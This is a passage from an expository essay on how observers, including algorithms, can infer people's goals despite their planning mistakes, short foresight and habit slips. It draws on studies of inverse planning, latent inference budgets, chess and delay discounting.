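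In a second experiment, every infant received the green toy after seeing it work twice and fail twice. When one adult had succeeded both times and another had failed both times, 68% of the infants turned to a parent. When the successes and failures did not depend on who pressed the button, only about 30% turned to a parent.

Slightly older children can work out why someone else has failed. Bridgers and Gweon describe an experiment with two- and three-year-olds, who learned that a toy's yellow button played music and its red button did nothing. An adult who didn't know this pressed one of the buttons, heard nothing and asked for help. Her goal was the same whichever button she pressed, but the children helped her in different ways. If she had pressed the yellow button, the toy must have been broken, and they fetched her another. If she had pressed the red one, they turned the toy over and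 showed her the yellow button.

A plan may fail because the person did not care about the outcome, thought too little, or faced a problem that hardly anyone could solve. An observer needs to distinguish between these explanations because only the first would be evidence that the person did not have the goal.

### Doors, Keys and Gems

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of judgement into an algorithm and tested it on a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems. The puzzle is a maze with a red, a yellow and a blue gem, and the player wants one of them. Locked doors block some corridors, and each key in the maze opens one door and then disappears.

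A player can therefore make a mistake that she can't undo. In one example, the blue gem is behind more than one door. The player picks up a key, ignores two others at the bottom of the maze, and opens the first door. She has no key for the next door and can no longer get back to the two she ignored. She can never reach the blue gem now, but anyone watching can tell that she wanted it.

The Boltzmann model gets this wrong because it assumes that she plans perfectly and only sometimes fails to take the best action. Opening the door leaves her unable to get the blue gem, so the model treats that action as evidence against the blue gem being her goal. Her later actions provide no further information under the model, because none can bring the gem closer and all are therefore equally good for that goal.

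### A planner that thinks a few steps at a time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place the mistake in the planning instead. Their simulated player doesn't solve the whole maze before moving. She goes through the following steps:

1. If she has a plan that covers her present situation, she takes its next action without further thought.
2. If her plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, she draws a search budget, counted in positions, at random.
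3. She searches outwards from where she is until she has spent the budget, then adopts the path to the last position she chose to examine.
4. She follows that path and plans again when it ends.

The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution. With the usual settings, the player has a 5% chance of flagging at each position she considers, and she stops searching when she flags for the second time. The chance of a budget of exactly n positions is

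P(n) = (n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ · 0.05²

The average budget is 38 positions. About one budget in ten is below 10, and one in 28 is 100 or more, so the same player sometimes thinks carefully and sometimes hardly at all.

The search is a noisy version of A* ("A star"), a standard method for finding short routes. For each position s that she could examine next, she adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to an estimate of the distance that remains to the goal, h(s). She then picks a position with a probability proportional to

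exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / γ)

where γ sets how erratic the search is. This is the same exponential rule as in the Boltzmann model, but it governs which position she thinks about next instead of which action she takes. With γ = 0.1, a position that seems one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be her next choice. With γ = 0.5, it is only about seven times less likely.

She goes wrong because of the estimate h(s), which in the blue gem example is the length of the path to the gem as if the doors did not exist. A position just beyond the first door therefore seems very promising. A short search goes straight there and stops, and she spends her key. A longer search would have reached the next door, found no way through, and turned to the positions near the spare keys. With the same goal and the same way of thinking, she would solve an easy maze.

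### Inferring the goal from the moves

Inverse planning means asking which goal would have led a planner to act as the player did. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal g after a series of observations o is

P(g | o) ∝ P(g) × Σ P(plans | g) × P(o | plans)

where the sum runs over every series of partial plans that the player might have made. There are far too many of these to list, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a sample. They call their method sequential inverse plan search.

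The observer starts with a set of imaginary players, for example 30 for each gem the real player might want. Each one draws a budget and makes a partial plan, as the real player is assumed to do, and all start with the same weight. After every move, the observer compares each imaginary player's position with the real player's and reduces the weight of those that don't match. Under the paper's settings, being one square off divides an imaginary player's weight by about 3,000. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by the imaginary players who have that goal.

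Suppose the real player now opens the first door in front of the blue gem. If 12 of the imaginary players who want the blue gem did the same, along with 2 who want the yellow gem and 1 who wants the red, the blue gem has 12/15 of the remaining weight, or 80%. This weight depends only on how often players who wanted each gem would have made this move, not on whether the blue gem is still within reach. Short-sighted players who want the blue gem often open the door even when the gem is out of reach.

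When a few imaginary players hold most of the weight, the observer copies them and discards most of the others. This could eliminate a goal too early, so the method sometimes proposes a new goal near the player's current position. It may also return an imaginary player to the point where she diverged from the real player and let her plan again from there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found these repairs necessary for badly mistaken plans, but the repairs are hard to tune and were not used in the main accuracy tests.

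The observer also needs much less computation, because an imaginary player only needs a new plan when the old one runs out. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, told Gordon (2020) in *Building machines that better understand human goals* that inferring someone's goals doesn't require thinking further ahead than they do. In the gem mazes, the method examined about 2,100 positions on average. The standard version of the Boltzmann method tried 250,000 and still couldn't identify which of the three gems the player wanted.

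Modelling a mistake as an error in the plan, rather than in each action, also changes how much it counts against a goal. Suppose a player walks ten steps towards a door before remembering that she needs a key. If each step is a separate slip with a probability of one in ten, the detour lowers the log-likelihood of her true goal by 33 bits. If she instead forgets about keys in one plan out of ten and then carries out that plan, the same ten steps lower it by only 3.3 bits, because they all follow from one error.

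### Comparisons with people and with other methods

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to watch ten routes through the mazes and judge every six steps which gem the player wanted. Six of the routes contained a detour or a fatal mistake. The method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann baseline. On one route, where the player turned back to fetch a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The Boltzmann model still favoured the wrong gem after the player turned back, because it treats retracing steps as fairly likely random noise.

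Eight people is a small sample, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the study a pilot. However, the researchers gave the baseline some help. Calculating the best action everywhere in the maze took too long, so they concentrated its calculations on positions they knew the players would visit.

Another test measured how often the method identified a person's actual goal, rather than how often it agreed with human observers. Five people played 30 games each. Three quarters of the way through a route, the method's top choice of gem was correct 79% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a word puzzle with five possible goals, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People don't plan exactly as the simulated player does, so the method can work with a planner that is only roughly right.

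Other methods are more accurate than inverse plan search on some routes. On a set of simulated routes, both good and bad, the Boltzmann baseline was right 80% of the time at the three-quarter mark, compared with 74% for inverse plan search. A quarter of the way through, however, the baseline was right only 44% of the time, while inverse plan search was already at 74%. An older method, plan recognition as planning, treats a plan as exponentially less likely the longer it is than the best one. It was right every time when players took the best route, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation.

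Plan recognition as planning assumes that the goal is still achievable, so it can't reliably infer the goal after a fatal mistake. On one failed route, it returned to equal probabilities for all three gems, although it had already ruled out the red one. On another, it inferred that the player wanted the yellow gem, the only one she could still get. Inverse plan search inferred the blue gem in both cases, slightly before the failure was complete.

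### Mistaken goals and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to include two kinds of mistake besides planning errors. A player can slip, or she can temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to write "fiery" has "firey" in mind.

An observer can often tell these mistakes apart by how long they last. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the house without her keys. If she turns back after one step, she may just have taken a step too many. If she walks all the way to the bus stop first, she probably forgot the keys when she made her plan.

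The first experiment used 16 routes through the gem mazes, and the analysis covered the judgements of 18 people. Participants earned more for putting a high probability on the right gem. In one trial, the red gem was behind two doors. The player used a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, and got stuck at the second. People named the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the player would never reach it. The new model did the same. The Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem, because it was the only one the player could now reach without a key.

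The second experiment used data from 27 people, who watched a player stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one trial, the player wanted "pear" but built "paer". People named "pear" once all four letters were in the tower, and stayed confident while the player corrected the mistake. They inferred the word roughly as a noisy-channel spelling program does. The Boltzmann model gave "reap" a higher probability, because turning "paer" into "reap" takes fewer moves than turning it into "pear".

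The full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 for the mazes and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than any simpler model's. Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to maximise this correlation. This could have favoured the model with the most settings to adjust, so they also compared the models across all the settings they had tried. The full model still did better in nearly every case.

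Simpler models sometimes did slightly better on a particular kind of mistake. When players in the mazes only slipped, models that allowed only slips fitted human judgements best. The Boltzmann model also did surprisingly well on the short-sighted plans in the block task. Players there had to undo only one or two actions, so a planning mistake looked much like a slip. The planner matters most when a mistake lasts a long time or can't be undone.

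People judged the player's goal well even when they didn't notice a mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether the player had gone wrong, participants detected 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% of those with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

In both papers, the observer had a complete map and a list of at most twenty possible goals. A person watching a stranger in a town has neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the short list of goals as a main limitation of their method.

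### Credit for a plan that cannot succeed

Inverse plan search shows how an observer can recognise the goal behind a failed plan. Kosoy's graded measure depends on how well a policy serves its goal, so it is less obvious how the measure can give a failed plan any credit. The measure already allows for bad luck, but the player who wasted her key wasn't unlucky, because she would fail again if she played the same maze in the same way.

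If the measure were based only on this maze, her score would be minus the length of the goal, because her policy earns nothing there and every other policy does at least as well. She would then score no higher as a seeker of the red gem than a player who stands still.

The credit has to come from other mazes. Her policy covers every maze she might face, and the prior gives weight to many of them. Suppose that there are 100 equally likely mazes and that her way of playing gets the red gem in 60 of them, though not in this one. Suppose also that random play has a 1% chance in each maze, so that it solves one of them on average. If the observer draws a policy by choosing every move in every maze at random, the chance that it solves at least 60 is

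Σ C(100, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 60 to 100, ≈ 1 / 2³⁰⁶

Her goal is therefore worth about 306 bits before the deduction for its length. If she had solved this maze too, for a total of 61, it would have been worth 313, so a failure that was certain lowers the value by only 7 bits.

The same count distinguishes the red gem from other possible goals. If she ends up with the yellow gem in 2 of the 100 mazes, a random policy would do at least as well about a quarter of the time, which gives the yellow gem a score of 1.9 bits. The two goals take equally long to state, so the red gem scores 304 bits higher, even though she will never get it in the maze where the observer watches her.

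Kosoy's own draw favours simple policies and would give a much lower figure, because "head for the red gem and open any door in the way" is a short program that might solve many of the easier mazes. The credit would still come from the mazes where her policy works.

An observer who sees only one maze doesn't know that she would solve 60 of the others, but he can estimate that number with the planner model. Once he has inferred a goal and a rough search budget from her moves, he can run the planner with both in the other 99 mazes and count how often it succeeds.

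The result also depends on which mazes are in the set. If every maze had two doors in a row and put the spare keys in a far corner, a short-sighted player might solve none of them, and the measure would not show that she wants the gem. Kosoy's formula partly avoids this because it also searches over priors, which represent the player's beliefs rather than the mazes she meets. A prior under which one key is usually enough has a short description, and her policy does well under it. With that prior, the formula describes her as someone who wants the red gem and expects mazes to be easier than they are. This description resembles the planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which estimates distances as if the doors were not there.

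## People who can think only so many steps ahead

In a thought experiment from an online forum, a woman must say whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and someone will shoot her in the foot if she is wrong. She gets it wrong. The sensible conclusion is that she couldn't work out the digit. An observer who assumed that people always do what serves them best would instead conclude that she likes being shot when she is asked about mathematics. But if someone had simply offered to shoot her in the foot and she had accepted, the observer would have good reason to think that she wanted it.

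The injury is the same, but avoiding it takes far more calculation when it depends on a digit of pi. Write p for the chance that she can find the right answer in the time she has, and suppose that she guesses when she can't. If she wants to keep her foot, she answers wrongly with probability (1 − p)/2. If she wants to be shot, she answers wrongly with probability (1 + p)/2, because she gives the wrong answer on purpose whenever she knows the right one. A wrong answer therefore provides

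log₂ [ (1 + p) / (1 − p) ]

bits of evidence that she wants to be shot. For a distant digit, p is practically zero, and so is the evidence. If the question is about the third decimal place and she has a 90% chance of remembering it, a wrong answer is worth 4.2 bits. If she has a direct choice and understands it 999 times in 1,000, choosing to be shot is worth 11 bits.

An observer rarely knows p, because it depends on the person's search budget. The observer usually has to estimate that budget from the same choices used to infer the person's goal.

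### Fitting a goal and a budget together

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, propose a way to estimate both at once. The budget is "latent", or hidden, because the observer sees what a person does but not how long they searched. In their model, a person makes each decision as follows:

1. She draws a search budget b at random. Some people usually draw large budgets and others small ones.
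2. She searches for b steps, looking for whatever serves her goal.
3. She picks an action, favouring those that look best according to what she has found so far.

Write R for her goal and η for the numbers that describe how her budgets vary. The observer doesn't know which budget she drew, so the probability of an action a in a situation s is a sum over all of them:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | η) × P(a | s, R, b)

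The observer then adjusts R and η together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. If the records come from several people with the same goal, the observer can fit one R for all of them and a separate η for each.

Jacob and colleagues' player starts a new search at every decision, whereas the planner for the gem mazes usually follows a plan until it runs out.

The sum needs a result for every possible budget, but a single search can supply them all. Jacob and colleagues use only anytime algorithms, which are searches that can stop at any point and still give an answer. Each step must build on the one before with a fixed amount of extra work. A 20-step search therefore produces the results for budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and the observer can record each one along the way. This takes 20 steps in total, whereas a separate search for each budget would take 1 + 2 + …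 + 20, or 210. For budgets of up to 100 steps, the figures are 100 and 5,050.

### The two-star maze

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the model with a player in three mazes. In the first, she walks to a blue star, so she presumably gives it some value. In the second, she could reach either a blue star or an orange one, and she goes to the orange. In the third, the orange star is no farther away, but the route to it is harder to find, and she goes to the blue star.

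A perfect planner would not change her choice of star between the two mazes, whatever each star was worth to her, because the best route is the same length in both. A limited search easily explains the change. She found the route to the orange star in the easy maze, but in the hard maze she reached her search limit before finding it.

The Boltzmann model can't explain it. In that model, the odds that she heads for the orange star rather than the blue one are

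exp(λ × (value of orange − value of blue))

where λ sets how reliably she picks the better action. The values are the true ones, which she would get by following the best route. They are the same in both mazes, so the odds have to be the same too. The formula has no term for how hard it was to discover what an action was worth.

Suppose that she makes ten trips through each maze, and takes the orange star on every easy trip and the blue star on every hard one. Under the Boltzmann model, she takes the orange star with the same probability q on every trip, so her record has probability q¹⁰(1 − q)¹⁰. This is highest at q = ½, where it equals 1 in 2²⁰. Now suppose that her search needs 4 steps to find the orange star in the easy maze and 12 in the hard one, and that her budget is between 4 and 11 steps on 95% of trips. Her record then has a probability of at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The evidence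 favours the budget model by about 18.5 bits, minus a few bits for stating what her budget is.

Some versions of the Boltzmann model let λ vary with the situation, so that she is more erratic in hard mazes. This helps only a little, because as λ falls to zero, the odds in the hard maze fall to even but never favour the star she values less. Even at λ = 0, the model would treat the ten hard trips as ten fair coin tosses that all came up blue, and the budget model would still lead by about 8.5 bits.

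### Tests on simulated and real people

To test whether the fitting works, Jacob and colleagues simulated five players, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. When a player's search ended, she used the exits' distances and rewards to roughly estimate the value of each position she had reached.

The budget model correctly predicted 44% of the players' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that gave every player a budget of 20 steps. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model showed no significant difference between the players.

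These were ideal conditions, because the simulated players searched exactly as the model assumed. The other models did worse than random guessing, which should be right about a quarter of the time because the players could move in four directions. Jacob and colleagues don't explain why. They attribute the budget model's errors to mistakes in the rewards it inferred for the exits, though some errors would remain even with the right rewards, because the simulated players chose partly at random. The fitting therefore estimated how far the players could think more accurately than it estimated what they wanted.

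A test on people used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker tries to get a listener to pick the right one of three colours by describing it. A speaker whose colour is purple may call it "blue" when another of the three is a more obvious purple, but only if she has thought about how the listener will interpret the word. Her budget is the number of times she reasons this way.

The inferred budgets were plausible. The weakest pairs of players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes took the listener into account. But the budgets hardly helped identify the intended colour. When players were grouped by skill, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, the budget model scored 82.7% and the Boltzmann model 83.5%. A model that took every description literally scored 83.3%.

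In chess, the gain was small but consistent. Jacob and colleagues modelled players with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play one position at a time. When they grouped players by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves. A similar search of fixed length, fitted instead to how strongly players stuck to the moves people usually make, predicted 43.77%. The difference is about 48 moves in a test set of 12,040. The budget model also led by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points when they grouped the same data by the opponent's rating or the length of the game.

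The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as expected if they measure thinking. But the chess test doesn't show that the method can recover a goal. The researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, and they had already trained a network on about six million moves to judge how good each position was. Only the budgets were left to infer, so the test recovered the players' skill.

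An observer can also estimate a person's computation budget from how long they think. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess program that sets the length of its search at each position in proportion to the time a person would probably spend there.

### Planning depth and expertise

Chess is so complicated that it is hard to measure how far ahead a player looks. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. Their model of a player scores positions by counting features such as three pieces in a line, and searches the most promising continuations first. It also skips some features at random, as an inattentive person would.

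After the model was fitted to some of people's games, it predicted 41% of their moves in other games. Its searches also resembled what the players did while they thought. People took longer on positions where the model searched for longer, and they often looked at the squares it examined.

Thirty people then played over five sessions and improved by about 90 rating points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players did not get better at judging positions. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app, but their judgement of positions improved too.

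The estimated changes in depth are more trustworthy than the estimated depths. The model estimates that most people plan four to six moves ahead, more than they report. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, while people tend to stop. When the researchers added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell but still increased with expertise.

A person's search budget can change from one problem to the next. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave 65 people up to 90 puzzles in which they had to collect all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles, going to the nearest gem each time was enough. In others this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan up to eight gems ahead. They compared people's first attempts with model planners that looked different numbers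 of gems ahead. The best match was usually the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle. If everyone had a fixed budget of, say, three gems, the three-gem planner would have been the best match on every puzzle.

Part of this match follows from people's success, since a planner that looks fewer steps ahead can never solve the puzzle. Even so, the match is a reason for caution about using a planning budget measured on an easy task to explain a failure on a hard one, because the person may have thought much further ahead when the harder task required it.

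### Goals and depth on the road

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model people whose planning depth changes from moment to moment while their goal stays the same. They used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

Their method first learns a single reward together with several policies that pursue it, each looking a different number of steps ahead (2, 3, 5 or 10 for the road crossing). It then learns which mixture of policies best matches people's choices in each situation. Kim and colleagues found that this order worked better than learning the reward and the mixture at the same time.

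| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's choices, with no goal | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The table gives the share of people's actions that each method predicted on attempts it had not seen. Letting the depth vary improved the predictions, but a program that only imitated people did better. An observer who wants to know someone's goal can't choose a method by its predictions alone, because the best predictor here contains no goal.

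The inferred goal barely changed when the method allowed for limited planning. The new rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway, close to the agreement between two runs of the same method. Short-sightedness may not have distorted the standard method's rewards much in these tasks, or the two methods may share an error.

Separating the reward from the planning did make some behaviour easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues divided the road crossing into ten kinds of situation, based on the person's position and how close the cars were. The reward favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, but in six, people stood still more often than they stepped forward. They wanted to get across, and waiting often helped them do so.

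The inferred depth is only a rough measure of how far ahead people looked. For highway driving, estimates of how this depth changed near another car agreed only weakly between training runs.

Limits other than how many steps ahead someone can think can mislead an observer in a similar way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings because they can't attend to everything. Standard inverse reinforcement learning sometimes failed to capture the behaviour of such planners.

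### Changing the time or the difficulty

If someone makes a mistake because she didn't search far enough ahead, more time or an easier search should change the mistake but not her goal. An observer can test this by watching her with and without that help. The explanation succeeds if one goal, with two different limits on her search, accounts for everything she does. It becomes doubtful if the observer has to assign her a new goal whenever the time limit changes.

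In the hard maze, for example, the player who can't find the orange star and a player who prefers the blue one both go to the blue star, so watching more trips won't tell them apart. Jacob and colleagues mention that someone who knew the first player's budget could help her with a hint, such as to move right first. The same hint can also test which star a player prefers. Suppose that after hearing it, a player who wants the orange star reaches it 95% of the time, and one who prefers the blue star goes to the orange one only 5% of the time. Each trip to the orange star then provides 4.2 bits of evidence that the player wants the orange star, and five such trips provide 21 bits.

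Chess players offer a natural version of this test. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, chose two positions that had come up thousands of times in games of different lengths, from one minute per player to fifteen. In one, the move that a chess engine initially ranks best still ranks best after a deep search. In the other, the deep search finds a better move, which raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

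Players with more time thought for longer in both positions, especially the one where thinking could help. Their moves improved only in that position, and the weakest players improved most. We would expect this pattern if players always want to win and can do more computation when they have more time. A player who wanted to lose would have no reason to find better moves in longer games.

Two positions are a small sample, and people choose how long a game to play, so those in slower games may differ in other ways. But Kuperwajs and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared players by the time left on their clocks. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a program on human games, and its errors also varied with the clock. In positions where the players had really been short of time, its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to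 9.0% when it was told that they had plenty.

More time doesn't always make people play better. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move in four-in-a-row. They planned roughly 0.6 of a move further ahead with the longest limit than with the shortest, but their results did not improve. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search. An observer who expected extra time to reduce errors would have wrongly concluded that the players didn't care about winning.

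How well an observer can tell how far ahead someone plans also depends on the task. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated planners who looked one, two or three steps ahead as they searched for rewards in a branching tree. When the tree had only two levels, an observer who knew exactly how the planners worked identified their depth 33% of the time, no better than guessing. With five levels, the rate was 69%. The experiment didn't involve inferring goals, but it shows why an observer should vary the difficulty, because people who think different numbers of steps ahead can behave identically on an easy task.

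An observer who changes the conditions must also avoid changing the goal. A strict time limit may make someone care about finishing quickly, as it perhaps did for the people who left typos in hurried phone messages, and a short search can itself look like impatience. A hint or a clearer map avoids this problem because it shortens the search without making time more valuable.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing their estimates of planning depth by putting the same person under different amounts of time pressure. That experiment could also test the inferred goal. The observer would learn a reward from the person's hurried crossings, keep it fixed, and refit only the depth to a few unhurried ones. If the reward is right, it should predict the remaining unhurried crossings about as well as a reward learned from unhurried crossings alone.

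## Mistakes that match another goal

Offering a hint or more time helps an observer guard against mistakes that repeatedly match the same rival goal. Under the majority rule from the sorted books, the observer infers the true goal only if most of the disputed choices match it. Random slips rarely overturn that majority, but a short search or a strong habit easily can, because it repeats the same error. Someone who loses on purpose isn't making mistakes, though a generous observer may excuse his losses as mistakes.

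### Short search or impatience

A woman who can see only two steps ahead can choose between 10 coins now and 30 coins in three steps. She takes the 10 because she can't see the 30. A man who sees everything, but multiplies the value of a reward by 0.6 for each step of delay, also takes the 10, since 30 × 0.6³ is about 6.5. Anyone whose factor is below about 0.69 makes the same choice, because 30 × 0.69³ is just under 10.

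She wants as many coins as possible, no matter when they come. The rival goal is to have coins soon. If she faces this choice 20 times, the two goals favour different options each time, and she always picks the one that fits the rival goal. An observer using the majority rule therefore concludes that she is impatient, and another thousand choices like these would only make the observer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

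Changing the amounts and delays helps a little. She would wait two steps for 11 coins, while the man would want at least 28. He would wait three steps for 47 coins, while she would miss any reward that far away. Her choices rule out a constant discount factor, but another form of impatience could still explain them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats limited planning as a form of discounting that gives full weight to rewards within a set number of steps and none to later ones. Someone who sees all the rewards but cares only about those in the next two steps would make the same choices as she does.

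Foresight usually fades gradually, and then it looks even more like ordinary impatience. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a perfectly patient person who has to imagine what a future reward will be worth. Her impressions are right on average but less reliable for distant rewards, so she sensibly adjusts them towards the usual value of such things. Suppose that the usual value is zero and that the variance of her errors grows in proportion to the delay t. On average, she then acts as if she multiplied each reward by

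D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where α is the error variance added per step, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. If α is 1, she treats 30 coins in three steps as 7.5 and takes the 10. The formula is the same as for hyperbolic discounting, a standard description of human impatience in which the value of a reward drops steeply at first and then levels off.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would do her 2 units of harm and hitting the hole would do 4, but most potholes do about 1 and she can't see this one well. Drivers in her position estimate the harm from the hole at 1.3 on average, so she drives on and hits it. We wouldn't conclude from this that she doesn't care about harm a few seconds in the future.

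Gabaix and Laibson then imagine a confused social scientist who assumes that such people really discount the future. They prove that he will recover D(t) from these people's choices and that his model will give the right probability for every choice, so no unexplained errors will make him suspicious.

Economists often measure impatience by comparing situations that differ only in their later payoffs. The more people's choices respond to the difference, the more economists infer that they care about the future. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that such a comparison narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, though not always to one. But a person who can't foresee the later payoffs will respond as weakly as one who doesn't care about them.

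### Making the later reward easier to see

The observer can tell the two explanations apart by adding a sign that points out the 30 coins, like the hint in the two-star maze. The sign makes the later reward easy to see without bringing it nearer. The woman then waits for the 30, while the man still values them at 6.5 and takes the 10.

If she waits on 20 occasions after the sign goes up, each goal matches 20 of her 40 choices, so a simple count gives a tie. But wanting as many coins as possible, combined with a two-step search, explains all 40 choices. Impatience explains only the first 20, unless the sign also changed what she wanted.

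Gabaix and Laibson cite a similar contrast in monkeys, from an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden. In an abstract task on a screen, the monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second. When the task resembled foraging but had similar delays, they discounted very little. The monkeys had probably misunderstood the abstract task.

Psychologists have tried something like the sign on people choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. A note beside the later sum reminds some of them of an event they have planned for that day, such as a wedding. The note makes the day easier to imagine without changing when the money arrives. In the review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, people became more willing to wait in 20 of 24 such experiments.

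Imagining a wedding might change what people want rather than what they can foresee. Two findings make better foresight the more likely explanation. Ciaramelli, Sellitto and colleagues (2019), in *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, tested 250 people and found that imagining the future reduced discounting only in those who said they had vividly experienced it in advance. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, found that recalling past events, which also takes people's minds off the present, did not reliably reduce discounting. Neither finding is conclusive, because a person who pictures an event vividly may also come to care more about it.

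In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) removed the delay from choices about delayed payments but kept the calculation. Participants valued payments such as $50 in 12 months, and also immediate payments such as $50 reduced 12 times by 4%, which is simply worth $30.64. They undervalued the immediate payments with only a few reductions and overvalued those with many, and their choices followed nearly the same pattern when the delays were real. The pattern therefore appeared even when every reward was immediate, although researchers would normally take it as strong evidence of a special attachment to immediate rewards.

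Not all impatience is an error of this kind. Participants who were confident in their choices about real delays still discounted later money, but at a nearly constant rate. The complexity of the calculation explains why discounting is so steep at first and then levels off, but people may also really prefer to have money sooner.

A wish to restrict one's own future choices is also evidence of real impatience. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the later benefit 30. When deciding whether to join, a hyperbolic discounter weights these by 1, ½ and ⅓, so the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and he buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so he goes home. If he had foreseen this, he might have paid someone to make him exercise. Gabaix and Laibson's patient person never wants such a restriction, because she expects her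 later judgement to be better informed. The absence of this wish shows little, because impatient people who don't foresee their own change of mind don't have it either.

### Habits that take over

On Saturday morning, a woman sets out for the market but drives towards her office by mistake. The two routes share their first ten junctions. At the eleventh she should turn left, but she turns right, as she does on weekdays, and passes four more junctions before she notices.

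Unlike a random slip, this error serves a goal that she has from Monday to Friday. That goal is short to state and fits all five of her disputed choices, so an observer who stopped watching here would infer that she was going to work. But she turns round, drives back through five junctions and passes six more on the way to the market, so 11 choices now favour the market and 5 favour work.

The five wrong choices were really a single error. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 incidents and proposed that people carry out familiar actions through learned routines, which need little attention once started. He describes what he calls a capture error: "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." In his own example, the route to the fish shop is almost the same as his way home. If he doesn't remember the fish shop where the routes divide,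 the routine continues and he arrives home without any fish.

Suppose that on Saturdays she drives towards the office out of habit on one in 50 trips to the market. Driving that way is then 50 times as likely if she is going to the office as if she is going to the market, which is 5.6 bits of evidence for the office. Suppose also that she turns back after 90% of these slips, but on only one in 200 trips when she is going to work. Turning back is then 7.5 bits of evidence for the market, which outweighs the earlier evidence for the office.

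Habit slips also follow a pattern that we would not expect if she wanted to be at the office. They replace a less common action with a more common one, so she will rarely drive to the market by mistake on a Monday. They happen where the two routines overlap, and Norman quotes the psychologist James Reason's observation that they are most likely when the person's mind is on something else. If she started from a friend's house across town, she would have no familiar route to follow out of habit, but she would still go to the office if she really wanted to be there.

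Sometimes people are slow to correct a slip. William James described absent-minded people who went upstairs to change for dinner, took off one garment after another, and got into bed. In another of Norman's cases, a smoker went to buy cigarettes from a machine but put the money in the coffee machine, couldn't get it back, and took the coffee without really wanting it. Anyone who saw only this would have inferred a wish for coffee, but the smoker then fetched more change and came back for the cigarettes.

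People don't always notice their slips. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but asked him to adjust the window. The passenger was confused, and the driver repeated the request several times. According to Norman, the driver was checking whether the word "window" came out clearly, not whether it was the right word. A repeated slip like this can look deliberate, because repeating an action usually suggests that it was intended.

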